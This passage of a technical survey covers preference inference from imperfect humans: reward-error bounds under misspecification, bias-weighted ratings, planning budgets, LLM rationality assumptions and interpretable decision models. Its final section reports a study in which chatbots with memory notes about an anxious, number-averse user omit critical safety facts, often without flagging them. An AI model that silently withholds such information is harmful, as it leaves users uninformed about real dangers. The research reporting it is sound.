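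The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts except in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, so this person is close to the model overall but differs from it wherever there is data. Hong and colleagues argue that a person's deviations are unlikely to coincide with the data this way in practice, which seems right.

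The encouraging result puts a limit on the average error:

average of ‖w̃ − w‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence)

Here w is the list of numbers that defines the true reward function, w̃ is the inferred list, and the divergence is averaged over the situations the person reaches. The bound is on the squared error, so halving the guaranteed limit on the error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

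The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. But Hong and colleagues found a 3×3 grid where the condition fails for a nearly optimal person. Moving up is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. If c is tiny, the condition holds but the guarantee is nearly useless.

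In simulations with myopic demonstrators and with demonstrators who had false beliefs about how their actions worked, the reward error shrank as the assumed model of the demonstrator improved. In another test, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the players and used it as the demonstrator. As they moved the assumed model from a near-optimal player toward this network, the estimate of where the players wanted to land improved. The test includes mistakes that nobody programmed, but it shows a benefit only when the assumed model moves directly toward the true one.

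Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues' measure of error can be tiny for two reward functions that rank every policy in opposite orders, because flipping the signs of values that are all close to zero barely changes them. They also object that the encouraging result assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds.

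They prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the person's discount rate can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. This can happen because a reward function can include a bonus for entering a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it. At one discount rate the two cancel exactly, so behavior doesn't reveal them, however large they are. At a slightly different rate they don't fully cancel, and if the bonus is large enough, the difference outweighs the rest of the reward. A similar problem arises when the observer is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

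Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a small error in the discount rate does limited damage. Both results can be true because they apply to different sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover any reward function, including ones with enormous hidden bonuses, whereas the only unknown in the Lunar Lander tests was the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid their result, provided the true one stays in the set. An imperfect model is therefore safer when the observer already knows more about what the person could want, as with someone landing a spacecraft rather than planning a career.

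A wrong positive β is a milder problem, because it only rescales a Boltzmann-rational person's inferred values and leaves the ranking of policies correct. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to treat a misjudged level of randomness as a rescaled reward function. This works only when one β applies to all the data. Giving some choices a lower β than others changes how much each choice counts, which can change the ranking.

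### Giving less weight to suspect ratings

Horter and colleagues use that effect to train language models on biased ratings. For each comparison, a second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets its own β:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of about 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 gets about 0.002, so low that the comparison has almost no effect on the reward model.

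The questions came from a collection of about 30,000 test cases covering 29 biases, each with a least biased and a most biased answer. Horter and colleagues simulated raters by creating four labels for every question, three marking the most biased answer as better and one marking the least biased answer as better. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. Mistral-7B chose the least biased answer 42.4% of the time before fine-tuning, about 1.8% after fine-tuning with a fixed β, and 67.6% with the adjusted β.

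The fixed β was bound to fail because any fixed positive β ranks the more popular answer higher. If each label has its own β, the Boltzmann formula ranks the sound answer higher when its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. The judge has to assess the chosen answer because β must differ between sound and biased labels. In a smaller test on another set of questions, Horter and colleagues set β from how likely the question was to provoke bias, whichever answer the rater chose. That lowered β equally for sound and biased labels, and accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β.

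Accuracy with the adjusted β was higher when fewer labels were biased. With equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, accuracy was 82.7% with the adjusted β, compared with 47.9% with a fixed β. With five biased labels for every unbiased one, it was 53.5%, compared with 1.8%.

The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Across types of bias, the rank correlation between the judge's accuracy and the model's improvement was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. The model's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate.

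Every question had the same three-to-one split of labels in favor of the wrong answer, so all the information about which answer was sound came from the judge. The judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time on held-out questions, and the reward model learned largely from its verdicts. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed those scores. Real ratings don't come labeled with the bias that might affect them, and real raters wouldn't make the same mistake on exactly three quarters of the labels for every question. The experiment therefore shows that the method can filter out errors a judge can identify, but not how many of those errors real ratings contain.

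### The charge of paternalism

The judge's standard of error is a normative assumption, and lowering β partly overrules what a rater said. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model do this risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts can save people effort, but a language model need not inherit them, especially when its users may accept its answers with little questioning.

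This is a good reply for errors of logic. In a well-known experiment, most people who read about Linda, a former student activist, judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, and most people would presumably want the mistake corrected. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) counts overriding people as unjustified paternalism when they act on well-informed and considered values, but hardly anyone has a considered preference for getting probabilities wrong. Taking every choice at face value also has drawbacks. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that ignorance, addiction or severe hyperbolic discounting sometimes leads people to prefer things that harm them.

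The reply is weaker when the supposed bias concerns how much someone values something. In their interview, Shah gave eating cake as an example of a short-term bias that a system shouldn't mistake for indifference to health. Filan objected that a person can care about living a long time and still eat some cake. Experiments can show that people in general discount the future inconsistently, but not that a particular slice was a mistake. A judge that treats the slice as a bias would give the choice less weight even if the person had thought it over. Asking raters about the comparisons the judge flags would partly answer the objection, but Horter and colleagues' method doesn't include this step.

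## Experiments with people and with language models

With real people, researchers can check a predicted choice but not an inferred preference, so they need a substitute standard. Some compare the inference with other people's judgments or with a goal they assigned to participants, while others only predict behavior. How much researchers can learn about preferences from an experiment depends on how good that standard is.

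Evans and colleagues compared a program's inferences with people's judgments. The program uses Bayes' rule to infer which combination of tastes, beliefs, noise and hyperbolic discounting best explains a person's walks to lunch. In one test, a simulated person eats at a donut store on two walks. On a third, he takes a long detour to a vegetarian café that avoids a donut store. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that he prefers donuts. The full model gives a 59% probability that he prefers the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% also judged that he prefers the café.

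Twenty-seven people out of 50 is too close to an even split to show much. A larger experiment is more convincing. Its 120 participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and they gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard than human judgment was a priority for later work.

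### Inferring how far someone plans ahead

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) jointly infer a person's goal and how much planning the person does. This is the closest work in this literature to the predictive model of bounded rationality in ARCHES Direction 5. Their opening example is a walker in a maze with an orange star and a blue star. When both stars are easy to find, the walker goes to the orange one. When the route to the orange star is made harder to find but not longer, the walker goes to the blue one.

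Boltzmann rationality can't explain the switch, because it takes no account of how hard an action's value is to work out. A limit on how far the walker can plan explains it easily. The method has four steps:

1. Choose an algorithm that improves its answer gradually and can stop at any point, such as a search that looks one move further ahead at each step. The number of steps is the person's *budget*.
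2. For a candidate reward function r, run the algorithm and record how likely each action is at each budget b.
3. Average over the budgets, weighting each by how often this person uses it:

   P(action) = Σ over b of P(b | person) × P(action | situation, r, b)

4. Adjust the reward function and the weights until they best explain the observed actions.

In step 2, trying all the budgets takes about as long as trying only the largest, because a search that looks 20 moves ahead passes through every shorter search on the way.

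An example with invented numbers shows how the budget changes the inferred goal. Suppose the walker is equally likely to prefer either star, and equally likely to have a fixed budget of 3 steps or 10. The walker heads for the best star within the budget 90% of the time and for the other star 10% of the time. On the first walk, both stars are within 3 steps, and the walker takes the orange one. On the second, only the blue star is within 3 steps, the orange star is 8 steps away, and the walker takes the blue one.

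| Preferred star | Budget | Chance of orange on walk 1 | Chance of blue on walk 2 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Orange | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Blue | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

An observer who assumes a budget of 10 compares 0.09 with 0.09 and learns nothing about the preference, because the two walks cancel out. An observer who knows that the budget is 3 compares 0.81 with 0.09 and is 90% sure that the walker prefers orange. An observer who doesn't know the budget adds the rows, gets 0.90/1.08, or about 83%, for orange, and is also 83% sure that the budget is 3. A system that reached this conclusion could tell the walker which way to turn for the orange star, instead of helping them reach the blue one faster.

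Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated walkers in mazes with five exits, where they knew the walkers' true budgets and preferences. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of how much the walkers valued each exit, which the method recovered less accurately than the budgets.

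The second test used records of real people playing a game in which a speaker sees three colors and describes the one the game has assigned, and a listener has to pick it out. Someone might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more obvious purple. Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret the words. The method inferred that the weakest pairs of players spoke literally and that stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about each other, which is plausible. But inferring budgets hardly helped to identify the assigned color. Accuracy was 84.0% with separate budgets for each skill level, compared with 83.9% for the Boltzmann version and 83.3% for a purely literal reading. With separate budgets for each difficulty level, it was 82.7%, lower than all three.

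In the third test, on chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win and tested how well their method predicted each player's next move. The inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The method predicted about 44.2% of moves correctly. A rival method that varied how widely players explored, instead of how long they searched, predicted 43.6% to 43.8%, and a model that imitated players without any search predicted 42.1%.

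The budgets inferred for real people seem to measure something real, but there is little evidence yet that they improve the inferred goals. A better test would assign people destinations in mazes of varying difficulty and check whether allowing for a budget makes their destinations easier to infer when they get lost.

### Language models that expect people to be rational

Chatbots also interpret what people do, although nobody gives them an explicit planner. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models current in spring 2024. The first task was to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The study compared the models' predictions with people's actual choices in 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

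Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with people's choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff over many plays). The table gives the rank correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
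| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated only 0.48 with the rule, so all five models expected people to follow it more closely than they did. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions matched neither the rule nor people's choices well, and GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

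The form of the question could explain part of this gap. If 60% of people took the better gamble in every problem, a model making the best single guess would pick the better gamble every time and look perfectly rational. But the results were similar when the models predicted the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The second task was to infer preferences from choices. Someone who takes one candy, X, over a pair of other candies probably likes X more than someone who takes X when nothing else is on offer. The models compared 47 choices of this kind to judge how strongly each suggested a liking for X. The standard was people's ranking of the same choices in an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for electric shocks, which people want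 to avoid. For Llama-3-8B, the weakest model, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.53.

These high scores show that the language models interpret choices as people do, but not that the interpretations are right. In the candy version, people's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a model that treats choices as noisy but otherwise rational. People seem to expect more rationality from others than they show themselves, and the language models' answers fit the same pattern. If a man buys lottery tickets because he overestimates his chances, an observer who expects him to be rational may conclude that he enjoys gambling.

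This also makes human judgment a weaker standard for Evans and colleagues' program. Their participants did mention temptation and false beliefs, but a detour around a donut store suggests temptation, whereas a list of candies doesn't suggest any particular mistake. People may allow for errors mainly when they can see a likely reason for one.

The figures from Liu and colleagues describe models that are more than two years old, and newer models may do better or worse. The benchmark *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) tests a related ability, though not whether models expect too much rationality. It measures models against 290 preferences, chosen by its designers, about how to carry out tasks. The strongest models made almost no errors in planning categorical tasks when told the preference, and struggled mostly with inferring it from a few demonstrations.

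### Learning people's shortcuts

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn the rules by which a person simplifies a decision. Their data are choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people said they looked only at whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others counted how many features favored each patient and picked the one with more.

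The model works in two stages. First it edits each feature of a patient, for instance by ignoring it or by treating all values above a threshold as equal. Then it adds up the edited features and compares the totals:

P(A over B) = logistic(Σ over features i of [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)])

Here Aᵢ is the value of feature i for patient A, and hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature, which the model learns from the person's choices. Suppose the rule for dependents gives 0 points for none and 1 point for any other number. A patient with one dependent then gets the same score for dependents as a patient with three. An ordinary linear model gives every additional dependent the same weight, so it can't represent this rule. Cousins and colleagues also allow one feature to change the editing rule for another.

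The main test was how well the model predicted each person's choices in cases it had not seen. The gain was small. In a study of 15 people, the new model and a linear logistic model both predicted 90% of choices. In a study of 40 people, the new model predicted 90% and the logistic model 89%. On simulated people whose shortcuts the researchers had programmed, the new model scored 89% and the logistic model 85%.

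The model's main advantage is that people can read the rules it learns. In the rules it learned for one participant, P4, the step from no dependents to one mattered much more than the step from one to two, and the years of life a transplant would add mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The logistic model learned neither rule, though its accuracy was nearly as high (76% versus 78%).

We can't tell from P4's choices whether those rules are mistakes. P4 might ignore the number of dependents to save effort, and would count them if someone pointed this out. Or P4 might believe that a parent of one child has as strong a claim as a parent of three. A hospital system meant to follow P4's values should correct the rule in the first case and keep it in the second. Because the rule is readable, someone could show it to P4 and ask which explanation is right. P4's answer would supply the normative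 assumption, although Cousins and colleagues say user studies are still needed to check how well people understand the learned models.

Cousins and colleagues also idealize people in their mathematics. They assume, for example, that the order in which the patients appear does not affect the choice, although sometimes it does. They acknowledge that a system built this way might follow an idealized version of human decisions instead of the way people actually decide. That may be an advantage if the aim is to remove errors, but it means the researchers have decided in advance that an effect of order is an error.

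### When instructions differ from intentions

People also make mistakes when they say what they want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on the person's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. A 2026 paper by Tiffany Horter and colleagues poses the same dilemma in its title, *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?*

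A robot can also ask people what they meant. Porfirio and Li (2026) propose interfaces that let people give an instruction naturally and then guide them to clarify it. *Distill* (2026) describes an online study of such an interface for a hospital robot. In one version, the researchers told participants that the robot had to make sure the patient had ibuprofen and the intensive care doctor had an X-ray file, and they used this assigned goal as the standard. Participants wrote instructions, and the interface then guided them to filter the steps, generalize the steps and mark the most important ones.

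Suppose a participant tells the robot to fetch the ibuprofen from the pharmacy. If a nurse nearby already has some, the trip is unnecessary, but a robot that assumes the participant wants every step would go anyway. The assigned goal lets researchers check whether the interface removes such steps, but it isn't something the participant personally wants. In a second version of the study, participants chose their own goals, which is more realistic but leaves researchers without an independent answer to check against.

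### A limitation saved as a wish

Chatbots with memory save notes about their users and apply them to later questions. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested what happens when a simulated user mentions a weakness while asking for help with something unrelated, such as organizing a garage or planning a dinner menu. The user says they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The model writes its own notes after the chat and has them later when it answers questions about money, health, law or safety.

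Each of 100 questions had a list of critical facts that a complete answer had to include. For example, someone with a gasoline generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. The answer has to warn about carbon monoxide, whether or not the user is good with numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the lists, GPT-6.1 Terra checked them, and Cahyono, who is not an expert in the subjects, reviewed them. An answer counted as incomplete only if two other language models agreed that it left out a critical fact.

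Four of the five models recorded the remark in at least 99% of cases, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 78%. GPT-6 Luna turned the remark into advice to "use gentle, reassuring language and avoid making tasks feel overwhelming". The table shows how often answers left out a critical fact, depending on which notes were in memory.

| Model | Only facts about the situation | Model's own note after the remark | Note that the user is anxious and bad with numbers | Note that the user prefers short, simple answers |
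|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 29% | 38% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 16% | 19% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 9% | 12% | 14% |

Between 75% and 94% of the incomplete answers that followed the remark gave no sign that anything was missing. The remark itself caused only part of the rise. When Cahyono compared answers after the same chat with and without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek, at 8 percentage points. The evidence is stronger when the note describes the user's traits directly. Such a note clearly raised the rate for DeepSeek (by 12 points), Gemini (10) and Haiku (7), compared with three irrelevant notes of similar length.

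The note about short answers had the largest effect, but it does state a preference. In the terms of ARCHES Direction 8, being bad with numbers is a fact about the user's planner, and it doesn't imply a wish to know less. Someone who struggles with numbers may need more help to understand an interest rate. DeepSeek's written reasoning suggests that it often made this mistaken inference explicitly. When its memory contained a note about anxiety, 61% to 78% of its reasoning records included a decision to leave something out because of the user, compared with 1% without such a note.

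Cahyono did not test whether the omissions harm real readers. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it made harmful or uninformed plans 20% to 23% of the time regardless of what was in memory, possibly because its training already covered the missing facts. A person who asks a chatbot about a generator may not know those facts.

The models omitted important information less often when they worked in two steps. They first listed one to three things the user had to know, without seeing the notes about the user's personality, and then wrote a simple answer that included them. Cahyono tested this with a user who asked the model to keep it simple and whom the notes described as anxious and fond of short answers. The share of incomplete answers fell from 68% to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek. Telling the models not to leave out important information reduced it only to 58% for Gemini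 and 31% for DeepSeek.
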